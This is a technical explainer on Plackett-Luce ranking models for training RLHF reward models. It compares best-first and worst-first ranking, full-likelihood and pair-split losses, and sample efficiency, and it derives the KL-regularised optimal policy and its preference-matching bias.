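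Rankings therefore provide no evidence about whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Suppose a second prompt asks for a poem, and all three poems are terrible, but a judge's odds between them are again 4 to 2 to 1. The rankings would look exactly like those for the blue sky. A reward model assigns a number to every response, but the overall level for each prompt depends on the network's initialization and whatever else has shaped its parameters, and the rankings don't correct it. It would be a mistake to delete every response with a negative reward, or to assume the policy handles a prompt badly because its average reward there is low. Comparing two policies by their average reward on the same prompts avoids this problem, because the unknown constants cancel. To learn the levels, the developer needs other evidence, such as absolute ratings.

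The shift symmetry also explains why the three gradients for the ranking ABC added up to zero, as they do for any ranking. Moving all the rewards up together at speed 1 changes the log-likelihood at a rate equal to the sum of its derivatives, and the symmetry makes this rate zero:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{K} \frac{\partial \log P}{\partial r_m} = 0$$

The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, but adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged, so if a best set of rewards exists, it is not unique. If the rewards can vary independently, gradient steps don't change their average. With a neural network the average can change, because a change to the shared parameters can move all the rewards at once.

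### Multiplying the rewards

Multiplying all the worths by the same positive constant leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the rewards by a constant can change them because it raises each worth to the power of that constant. Doubling the rewards in the example turns worths of 4, 2 and 1 into 16, 4 and 1, which raises the probability of ABC from 0.381 to $16/21 \times 4/5 \approx 0.610$. Halving the original rewards lowers it to 0.265, and as the multiplier approaches zero, the probability of each of the six rankings approaches 1/6.

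The multiplier works like an inverse temperature. When it is close to zero, the rankings are nearly random, and when it is large and positive, the judge almost always ranks the responses in order of worth. The most probable ranking stays the same unless the multiplier is negative.

Data on judges who sometimes disagree can therefore determine the scale of the rewards. A reward gap of 1 means odds of $e$, or about 2.7 to one. In the account with noisy rewards, multiplying both the rewards and the noise by the same number leaves every ranking unchanged, and Yellott notes that choices alone cannot reveal the true variance of the noise. Plackett-Luce removes this ambiguity by fixing the noise as standard Gumbel, so rewards are in effect measured in units of the judge's inconsistency. A careless judge therefore produces smaller reward gaps than a careful judge with the same opinions. The policy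 trained on those smaller gaps stays closer to the reference policy, because halving all the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$.

### Ranking from the worst up

With two responses, a judge can pick the better one or the worse one, and it makes no difference to the model. If the chance of picking a response as worse is proportional to the exponential of its negated reward, then

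$$P(B \text{ is worse}) = \frac{e^{-r_B}}{e^{-r_A} + e^{-r_B}} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = P(A \text{ is better})$$

The middle step multiplies the top and bottom by $e^{r_A + r_B}$.

Plackett-Luce lacks this symmetry, called reversal symmetry, for longer rankings, though it seems natural to expect it. Yellott gives the example of a listener who is told to rank three tones either from loudest to softest or from softest to loudest. Reversal symmetry means that each order is as likely under one instruction as the reverse order is under the other.

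*Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a study of ranking in web search, writes out the reverse model. The judge repeatedly eliminates the worst item left, with probability inversely proportional to its worth. If $y_1$ is still the best response and $y_K$ the worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P_{\text{worst first}}(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{-r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-r_j}}$$

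In the example, the chances of being eliminated first are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4 for A, B and C. The judge produces the ranking ACB by eliminating B first, with probability 2/7, and then C rather than A, with probability 4/5. The ranking therefore has probability 8/35, or 0.229, compared with 0.190 when the judge chooses the best first.

| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.381 | 0.381 |
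| ACB | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| BAC | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| BCA | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| CAB | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| CBA | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Both columns give the same probability for every pair. For example, A finishes above B two times in three in each column. But the weak response C comes first 14.3% of the time when the judge starts from the top, compared with 10.5% when the judge starts from the bottom. The strong response A comes last 10.5% of the time when the judge starts from the top and 14.3% when the judge starts from the bottom.

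No choice of worths can make the reverse model match the best-first column. In any worst-first model of this kind, once the judge has eliminated A, the odds between B and C are the same as when the judge sees only those two, which are also their odds overall. In the best-first column, B beats C two times in three overall, but in only 6 of 11 cases when A comes last.

The match for ABC is a coincidence of the worths in the example. Setting the two formulas equal for a ranking of three responses, and simplifying, leaves the condition

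$$w_2^2 = w_1 w_3$$

which means that the reward of the response in the middle of the ranking is exactly halfway between the other two. For ABC this holds, since $2^2 = 4 \times 1$. For ACB, with C in the middle, it would require 1 to equal 8. If every ranking is to match, each response must satisfy the condition when it is in the middle, and this is possible only if all the worths are equal.

### Luce's result and the shape of the noise

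Luce proved in 1959 that, for three or more items, the best-first and worst-first models agree only when every ranking is equally likely. *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018) calls the result simple but notes that it surprises many people. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak extended it in 1960, showing that three assumptions that each look harmless together imply that the judge is completely indifferent between the items: choices and rankings come from the same underlying random impressions, judges rank by making independent successive choices, and the direction of ranking does not matter.

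de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, show that the conflict remains without the assumption of successive choices. They suppose only that the judge has some random ranking in mind, and that both the best and the worst item come from it. If the choices of the best item satisfy Luce's axiom and the choices of the worst item satisfy the same axiom, all items must again be equally likely. The source of the trouble is thus the axiom, which can hold at one end of the ranking or the other but not at both.

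Yellott found a more intuitive explanation in Thurstone's account, where judges sort responses by reward plus noise. Reversing a ranking is equivalent to changing the sign of both the rewards and the noise. If the noise is symmetric, as normal noise is, changing its sign leaves its distribution the same, so the reversed rankings follow the same model with negated rewards. Gumbel noise is not symmetric, because it has a longer tail on the high side. A weak response occasionally gets enough positive noise to rank first, but a strong response seldom gets equally extreme negative noise. This asymmetry doesn't affect pairwise comparisons, which depend only on the difference between two noise terms, and that difference is always symmetric.

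Yellott then worked out which noise distributions give reversible rankings when the noise is independent and identically distributed across items. For all the usual distributions, including the normal, the gamma and the Gumbel, rankings of three or more items are reversible exactly when the noise is symmetric. Some distributions whose Fourier transform is zero in places are exceptions, including an asymmetric one that gives reversible rankings of three items but not of four. No asymmetric distribution gives reversible rankings for every number of items.

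A developer who wants reversal symmetry could therefore use normal noise, but would lose the simple formula. The Mallows model is also reversible. It starts from a reference ranking and makes other rankings less probable the more pairs they put in the opposite order. But when Ragain and Ugander fitted an approximate version to 5,000 rankings of ten types of sushi, it predicted new rankings worse than a model that treats all orders as equally likely.

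### How large the difference is

Yellott searched by computer for the largest gap between the two probabilities of a ranking of three items, and found none above 0.05. The largest gap in the example is 0.038. Yellott considered such differences practically undetectable in an experiment. That seems too strong given the amount of data available today: if the worths in the example were already known, a few hundred rankings of the same three responses would usually show which direction had produced them. In RLHF, though, a developer rarely has more than a few rankings of the same responses and has to estimate the worths as well.

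Ragain and Ugander compared the two directions on real rankings. Their score was the average negative log-likelihood of rankings held out of training, so lower is better.

| Data | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 5,000 full rankings | 14.24 | 14.13 |
| Ten smaller sets of full rankings | 5.52 | 5.59 |
| Votes in the Dublin North election | 8.36 | 8.69 |

The worst-first model fits the sushi rankings slightly better than the best-first model, and the difference is several times the standard error. For the ten smaller datasets, the difference is within the margin of error. The best-first model fits the election data better, but voters could stop after listing their favourites, so the data contain little information about the bottom of the ranking. Neither direction is right for human preferences in general, and the differences are small.

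The sushi data's publisher originally described the scores the wrong way round, so people who used them had the rankings backwards until a correction appeared. Such a mistake is easy to miss because a model fitted to reversed rankings can still look reasonable. Plackett-Luce even fitted the reversed sushi rankings slightly better than the correct ones.

### What to ask of judges

Since Plackett-Luce assumes a judge who chooses from the top down, the instructions can ask annotators to rank that way. If annotators instead strike out the worst response first, the worst-first formula fits their procedure better. A developer can compute it with existing Plackett-Luce code by reversing each ranking and negating the rewards. It makes sense to have all annotators rank in the same direction and to record which one they used.

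The choice matters most for responses in the middle. At the example's rewards, the ranking ABC gives these gradients:

| Response | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.429 | +0.476 |
| B | +0.048 | −0.048 |
| C | −0.476 | −0.429 |

The same ranking slightly raises B's reward under one formula and slightly lowers it under the other. Pair splitting has no direction, so it leaves B's reward unchanged.

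Instructions cannot guarantee that the matching formula will fit. An annotator may read all the responses, form an overall impression of each, and list them from best to worst only because the form asks for that order. The shape of the noise in those impressions then determines which formula fits better. A developer with enough rankings can fit both formulas and compare their predictions on rankings kept out of training, as Ragain and Ugander did.

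### Asking for the best and the worst

Judges can also name just the best and the worst response in a set. Marley and Louviere (2005) reported that this design was gaining favour over asking for only the best, a full ranking or ratings, and developed several classes of models for it. The two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs in a set of four responses, and 15 of the 36 pairs in a set of nine.

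The failure of reversal complicates the probabilities. If best choices follow Luce's axiom, the chance that a response is the worst is not a softmax of negated rewards. De Palma and Kilani show how to compute it from the chances of being best in smaller sets. In the example, C is the worst unless it beats A or B. We subtract the probabilities of these two events from one, then add back the probability that C beats both, which the subtraction counted twice:

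$$P(C \text{ is worst}) = 1 - \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.610$$

This matches the earlier sum over the rankings that end in C. With nine responses, the calculation needs 256 terms instead of 40,320.

Most software for such data uses a simpler model called MaxDiff. As de Palma and Kilani describe it, MaxDiff multiplies the softmax probability of the best response by the probability of the worst among the rest, which is a softmax over negated rewards. With three responses this is identical to Plackett-Luce, because only two responses remain for the second choice. With more than three, the models differ. For example, if responses A, B, C and D have worths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probability that a judge names A as best and D as worst is 0.200 under MaxDiff and 0.208 under Plackett-Luce.

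## Fitting a reward model to whole rankings or to pairs

When a judge has ranked several responses to a prompt, a developer can fit a reward model to the top choice alone, to all the pairs the ranking implies, or to the whole ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. For language models, Ziegler and colleagues used the top choice in 2019, and Ouyang and colleagues used pairs for InstructGPT in 2022. *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* (Zhu, Frick and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on whole rankings.

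The developers built Starling's reward model from a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on Nectar, a collection of preferences supplied by GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar contains 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million pairs. That is about 21 pairs per prompt, which is how many pairs a ranking of seven responses produces. The developers warned that the reward model probably shares GPT-4's biases, including a preference for longer responses.

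Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, still describe pairs, rather than whole rankings, as the popular choice for human judges, who may struggle to rank several candidates when the differences are subtle. They add that reward learning from the preferences of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, has also kept to pairs.

### Three losses for one ranking

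Number the responses by their place in the ranking, as before. The three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\sum_{j<k} \log \sigma(r_j - r_k)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The loss for the top choice is the first term of the full loss. With two responses, all three are the same.

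Computing time is no reason to prefer one loss over another. The network reads each response once to produce its reward, and a program can compute any of the losses from those $K$ rewards. Storing the pairs as separate examples takes more computation, because the network then processes 72 responses for a ranking of nine instead of 9. This gave Ouyang and colleagues a second reason, besides avoiding overfitting, to keep all the pairs from a prompt together.

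Each loss pushes winners and losers apart, pair by pair, and the losses differ in how hard they push. In the pair loss, the force between a winner and a loser is the probability that the loser would have won a contest between just those two. In the full loss, it is the probability that the judge would have picked the loser at the stage when the winner was picked. For the ranking ABC, with worths of 4, 2 and 1, the forces are:

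| Winner and loser | Top choice | All pairs | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2/7 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| A over C | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| B over C | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adding up the forces on each response gives the gradients:

| Response | Top choice | All pairs | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.429 | +0.533 | +0.429 |
| B | −0.286 | 0 | +0.048 |
| C | −0.143 | −0.533 | −0.476 |

Splitting the ranking into pairs pushes A's reward up more because it counts A's first place as two wins, one over B and one over C. The full likelihood counts it as a single win over both, and B and C share the resulting downward gradient. B's total gradient is therefore slightly positive under the full likelihood, whereas it is zero under pair splitting.

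Each term of the pair loss stays the same if we reverse the ranking and negate the rewards, because $r_A - r_B$ equals $(-r_B) - (-r_A)$. In the example, B's reward is halfway between the other two, so these two changes swap A and C. The pair loss must therefore push A and C equally hard in opposite directions and leave B where it is. The full loss lacks this symmetry because each denominator contains the responses ranked below the winner, and reversing the ranking would replace them with those above.

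When a dataset mixes short and long rankings, fitting to pairs also requires choosing how much weight each ranking gets. Ouyang and colleagues divided the pair loss by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine items counted about as much as a ranking of four. Without the division, the ranking of nine would count six times as much, because it has 36 pairs and the ranking of four has 6. Fitting the full likelihood doesn't require this choice, because maximum likelihood already gives each ranking a suitable weight if the Plackett-Luce model is right.

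### Why dependent pairs still give the right reward

The pairs in a ranking are not independent. If A finished above B and B above C, A must have finished above C. Splitting a ranking into pairs treats them as independent. Multiplying the three pair probabilities gives ABC a probability of 0.356 instead of 0.381, and assigns a probability of 0.178 to circular results, which no ranking can contain.

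The estimate is still consistent, meaning that it approaches the true reward as the number of rankings grows. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent, so the average pair loss depends only on how often each response beats each other response. Under Plackett-Luce, these frequencies follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same worths. Dependence between the pairs does change how much the estimate varies from one dataset to another.

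Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this by splitting the average loss for a pair into two parts. If the winner's true probability is $p$ and the reward model predicts $q$, then

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures the judge's unpredictability and does not depend on the reward model. The divergence is zero only when $q = p$. The true reward makes every divergence zero, so no other reward can have a lower average loss. The proof also covers rewards from a neural network, although training may not find the minimum.

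The argument holds only if the developer uses all the pairs or selects them without regard to the result. Suppose a developer keeps only the best and the worst response from each ranking. In the example, A comes first and B last in 19% of rankings, while B comes first and A last in only 5.7%, so A wins 77% of the retained A-B pairs instead of 67%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such pairs gives worths of 8, 2.4 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1, no matter how many rankings the developer collects. If the developer instead keeps only neighbours in each ranking, A wins 63% of its pairs with B, and the fitted gaps between worths are too small.

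Pair splitting also recovers the worths 4, 2 and 1 if judges strike out the worst response first instead of picking the best first, because the worst-first model with the same worths gives the same pair probabilities. Fitting the full best-first likelihood to these rankings would give about 3.67, 1.85 and 1, a small error that more data would not remove.

### How much precision splitting costs

Zhu and colleagues studied both methods for a linear reward,

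$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response, and $\theta$ is a list of weights. This corresponds to freezing the language model and training only the last layer. They measured the error of an estimate by how far it gets the reward gaps wrong, as a root mean square over all the pairs in the data.

With $n$ rankings, Theorem 4.1 bounds the error of the full likelihood and Theorem 4.2 bounds the error of pair splitting. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the bounds are

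$$\text{error}_{\text{full}} \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2\, n}} \qquad\qquad \text{error}_{\text{pairs}} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

Each bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $C$ is a constant. Quadrupling the number of rankings halves both bounds. The formula for $\gamma$ differs slightly between the theorems, but in both $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards widens. When one response is far better than another, judges almost always agree, so their answers give little information about how much better it is.

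These two bounds cannot settle whether whole rankings or pairs are better, because a bound shows only that the error is no larger than some amount. The bound for whole rankings is larger by a factor of 16 for four responses and 81 for nine, but Zhu and colleagues think the $K^4$ in it is probably an artefact of their proof, which uses worst-case estimates of the noise at two steps, each adding a factor of $K^2$ under the square root. They also treat $K$ as a small constant.

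Theorem 4.3 makes the comparison for large datasets. As $n$ grows, the errors of both methods approach normal distributions around zero:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{full}} - \theta^\star) \to \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; I^{-1}\big) \qquad\qquad \sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{pairs}} - \theta^\star) \to \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; H^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[GG^\top]\, H^{-1}\big)$$

Here $\theta^\star$ is the true list of weights, $I$ is the average curvature of the full loss, $H$ is the average curvature of the pair loss, and $G$ is the gradient of the pair loss for one ranking. If the pairs were independent, $\mathbb{E}[GG^\top]$ would equal $H$ and the second variance would reduce to $H^{-1}$. The pairs are dependent, so this equality fails. A standard result in statistics guarantees that the full likelihood has the lower variance if the judges follow the Plackett-Luce model.

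We can work out the size of the full likelihood's advantage for small cases, though the theorem does not give it. When A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, pair splitting needs about 1% more rankings than the full likelihood to estimate the gap between A and B equally well, 5% more for A and C, and 8% more for B and C. When all the responses are equally good, it needs 6% more rankings if each contains four responses and 14% more if each contains nine. In that case it never needs more than a third more, however long the rankings are.

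Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They drew random three-dimensional features and weights, then fitted reward models to between 10 and 500 simulated rankings of four or nine responses. Both methods converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine responses than with four.

Real reward models are nonlinear. When the features can change during training, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for pairs contains a term that does not shrink with more data. They leave open whether a better bound exists. Splitting rankings into pairs wastes only a few per cent of the rankings in these examples, so a developer who doubts that judges choose from the top down has reason to split them anyway.

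### When the data miss the decisive pair

An accurate reward on the pairs in the data does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with four responses to a single prompt. Apart from a third feature that is always zero, the responses have two features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
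| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Response 4 is the best. Of the dataset's $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between responses 1 and 2. These responses differ only in the second feature, so these comparisons provide evidence only about that feature's weight. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first feature.

Response 2 wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, although it is worse. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, since no other comparison contradicts the result. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, then picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 in true reward. Averaged over datasets, the loss is therefore at least 0.1, the figure in their Theorem 3.9, however large $n$ is, because all the extra comparisons are of a different pair.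 The average error over the pairs in the data still shrinks, since the misjudged pair makes up only $1/n$ of them.

A pair is a ranking of two, so the full Plackett-Luce likelihood has the same problem. The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism. They first collect all the weights $\theta$ that lie within the error bound around the estimate, a set that we can call $\Theta$. They then score each policy by the lowest reward that any of these weights would give it, and choose the policy with the highest score:

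$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta^\top\big(\phi(x,\pi(x)) - v\big)\big]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the policy's response to $x$. The vector $v$ contains the features of some reference response. Subtracting it matters because comparisons reveal only differences, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data.

With response 3 as the reference, the advantage of response 4 depends only on the second weight, which the data determine well. The deduction for uncertainty about response 4 therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The advantages of responses 1 and 2 depend on the first weight, so their deductions do not shrink. In 100 simulated datasets at each size from 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss approached zero, while the greedy policy continued to perform poorly.

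Nobody can compute the set $\Theta$ exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough substitute, because the penalty keeps the policy to responses for which the reward model has data.

A year later, the same three researchers proposed another remedy in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024). They consider three responses with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, where the first is compared with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third has a 0.27 probability of winning its one comparison, and if it wins, maximum likelihood puts its reward infinitely far above the others. The researchers blame such rare comparisons for the tendency of reward models to get worse after one pass through the data. Their method replaces the recorded winners with probabilities and, after each pass, adjusts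 these towards the reward model's predictions. The model still learns from pairs that appear often, but pairs that appear once or twice have little effect on it.

### What a longer ranking is worth

Seeing more responses helps little if the judge names only the best. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, studied an algorithm that has to rank $n$ items whose choice probabilities follow Plackett-Luce. In each round it picks $k$ items to show and learns which one won. It may stop once it has a ranking that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, misorders only items whose worths differ by less than $\epsilon$, on a scale where the best item has worth 1. The number of rounds it needs is of the order of

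$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

The set size $k$ does not appear in this bound, and Saha and Gopalan prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower order. Asking for the winner among 50 items is therefore no faster, up to a constant factor, than asking for the winner of two. If the judge instead ranks the top $m$ items in each round, the number of rounds falls by a factor of $m$. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) reaches the same conclusion about asking only for the winner, for the easier task of finding an item close to the best.

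The curvature of the log-likelihood explains why. If a response has probability $p$ of being chosen, the curvature with respect to its reward alone has size $p(1-p)$. For a choice among $m$ equally good responses, these curvatures add up to $1 - 1/m$, while for a single pair they add up to 1/2. Choosing the best of nine therefore gives as much information as $2(1 - 1/9) \approx 1.8$ judgements of separate pairs. No single choice can give more than two pairs' worth, but a ranking gives more because it contains many choices.

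The table extends this calculation to whole rankings of equally good responses. Each of the last three columns gives the number of separate judgements, on random pairs of the same responses, that would determine the rewards equally well in a large dataset.

| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Top choice only | Split pairs | Full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
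| 7 | 21 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but gives only about as much information as 12 separate judgements. Whether to collect rankings matters much more than which loss is used.

Whether a ranking is worth the labour depends on what takes the judge's time. Saha and Gopalan count rounds, so their analysis treats a set of nine as no more work than a pair. If reading takes most of the time, rankings are more efficient, since a judge reads nine responses to rank them but 24 to compare twelve separate pairs. If comparing takes most of the time, rankings lose this advantage, because sorting nine responses can take 19 comparisons even with the most efficient method.

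In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023), five people compared pairs of videos of simulated robot hands. Each comparison took 10 to 20 seconds, including the time to watch the videos, so the 1,000 comparisons in each round of training took roughly three to six hours of labour.

Memory and attention also limit the length of a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation from research on human judgement to compare no more than seven options at once. Starling's rankings seem to be at this limit, though a language model produced them, and the longest InstructGPT rankings exceeded it. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that judges stay equally careful as the list grows. If they become careless near the bottom of a list of nine, the extra choices are less informative.

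A developer can also choose which responses to rank together. With 100 candidates there are 3.9 million possible sets of four, too many to assess one by one in every round. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) develops a method for choosing informative sets efficiently when judges follow Plackett-Luce. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee, Yi and Oh have since proved that longer rankings improve learning when the sets are informative, which earlier analyses such as Zhu and colleagues' had not shown. In the same work's experiments, splitting the rankings into pairs ran faster than using the full likelihood and also performed better, the reverse of what the large-sample theory predicts.

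### A test with robots

Katkuri and colleagues compared the two losses on rankings made by a vision-language model. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each round of training, they made four requests to GPT-5.6 Luna, each asking it to rank three, four or five randomly drawn images of the arm's past attempts by progress on the task. They then fitted a reward to the accumulated rankings, either with the full likelihood or with split pairs. As a baseline, they made the same number of requests with only two images in each. The success rates below are averages over five training runs.

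| Images and loss | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, full likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Three, split pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Four, full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Four, split pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Five, full likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Five, split pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Two | 89% | 39% | 38% |

Averaged over the nine combinations of task and ranking size, the success rate was 52% with the full likelihood and 54% with split pairs. Only the comparison on Button Press with five images reached the usual threshold for significance, with success rates of 26% for the full likelihood and 7% for split pairs ($p = 0.045$). One such result in nine can easily arise by chance, and the $p$-value rose to 0.405 after the team corrected for this. If the true advantage is a few per cent of the data, as in the calculations above, five runs per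 condition were too few to detect it, because the standard errors were often above 10 percentage points.

More surprisingly, longer rankings did not clearly beat pairs. A request with five images yields ten implied pairs and a request with two yields only one, yet the two-image baseline tied for the table's highest success rate on Drawer Open with five-image rankings split into pairs. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive in each task under the full likelihood, but this gives the method three attempts per task and picks the best afterwards. They also note that a longer list may include images that look too similar for the model to order reliably.

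The team then reduced the budget to a single ranking of three images per round on Drawer Open. This required 182 requests during training, compared with 728 for the two-image baseline. Average success fell to 49% with the full likelihood and 55% with split pairs, compared with 89% for the baseline. Success rates in the five runs with the full likelihood ranged from 0% to 85%.

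## What policy results from Plackett-Luce rewards

Once a developer has fitted a reward, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The best policy for this objective has an exact formula, which resembles the Plackett-Luce model closely enough that we can compare the policy with the judge directly. We assume for now that the fitted reward is exactly right.

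### The formula for the best policy

For each prompt $x$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating it takes a lot of computation, because it is a sum over every possible response.

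To check the formula, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective makes the reference policy cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. In the earlier example with two answers about the sky, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A with probability 2/3. Its total is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, slightly above the 1.08 for a policy that gives A with probability 3/4.

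*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the reference policy exponentially tilted by the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the best policy does too, though that probability may be tiny.

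The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses and that training finds the maximum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what can happen when these assumptions fail, using small policies in which each token depends only on the one before. If valid outputs earn 1 and invalid ones 0, the formula at small $\beta$ keeps nearly all the variety among the reference policy's valid outputs. For all eight random base models, training made nearly every output valid but destroyed this variety. Other policies of the same restricted kind came closer to the ideal distribution.

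### A first choice among all possible responses

With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all responses. This is the probability that a Plackett-Luce judge would pick the response first if the judge could see every possible response. For other settings, the policy still makes a Plackett-Luce first choice, but the worth of a response becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, observes that such a policy satisfies Luce's choice axiom with these modified worths. The odds between two responses are

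$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $w_A/w_B$ is the judge's odds. So the policy's odds are the judge's odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, times the reference policy's odds.

Suppose the only possible responses are A, B and C, with worths of 4, 2 and 1. The table gives the best policy under several settings.

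| Reference policy (A, B, C) | $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In the first row, the policy gives each response exactly as often as the judge would rank it first. Halving $\beta$ squares the policy's odds, so A becomes four times as likely as B instead of twice. At $\beta = 0.1$, the judge's two-to-one preference for A over B becomes odds of 1,024 to one. The policy then almost never gives B or C, although the judge ranks one of them first three times in seven.

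The last row shows the effect of the reference policy, which gives B three times as often as A. The judge favours A over B by only two to one, so the trained policy still gives B more often than A. It also gives C, the worst response, as often as B.

Lowering $\beta$ would correct the order but could not reproduce the judge's probabilities. With this reference policy, a $\beta$ of 0.5 makes B twice as likely as C, matching the judge, but leaves the odds between A and B at only four to three. Correcting those odds would require a $\beta$ of about 0.39, which would make B three times as likely as C.

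The value $\beta = 1$ is special only because Plackett-Luce fixes the scale of the rewards. As Pitis remarks, any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until the reward scale is fixed.

### Matching the judge's preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that on matters of opinion, a policy should give responses in the proportions that people prefer them. They call a policy preference matching if

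$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

which is the first row of the table. They give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a language model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. If 51% of people prefer one response and the policy simply maximises reward, it will always give that one.

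Standard training has a penalty to prevent this, but Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty introduces its own bias. The best policy matches the judge only when $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform, and no real language model is uniform over texts. If people are evenly split between two responses and the reference policy favours one by 99 to 1, the trained policy favours it by 99 to 1 as well. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the policy practically ignores a minority preference. Replacing the penalty's KL divergence with another from the same broad family doesn't remove the reference policy's influence.

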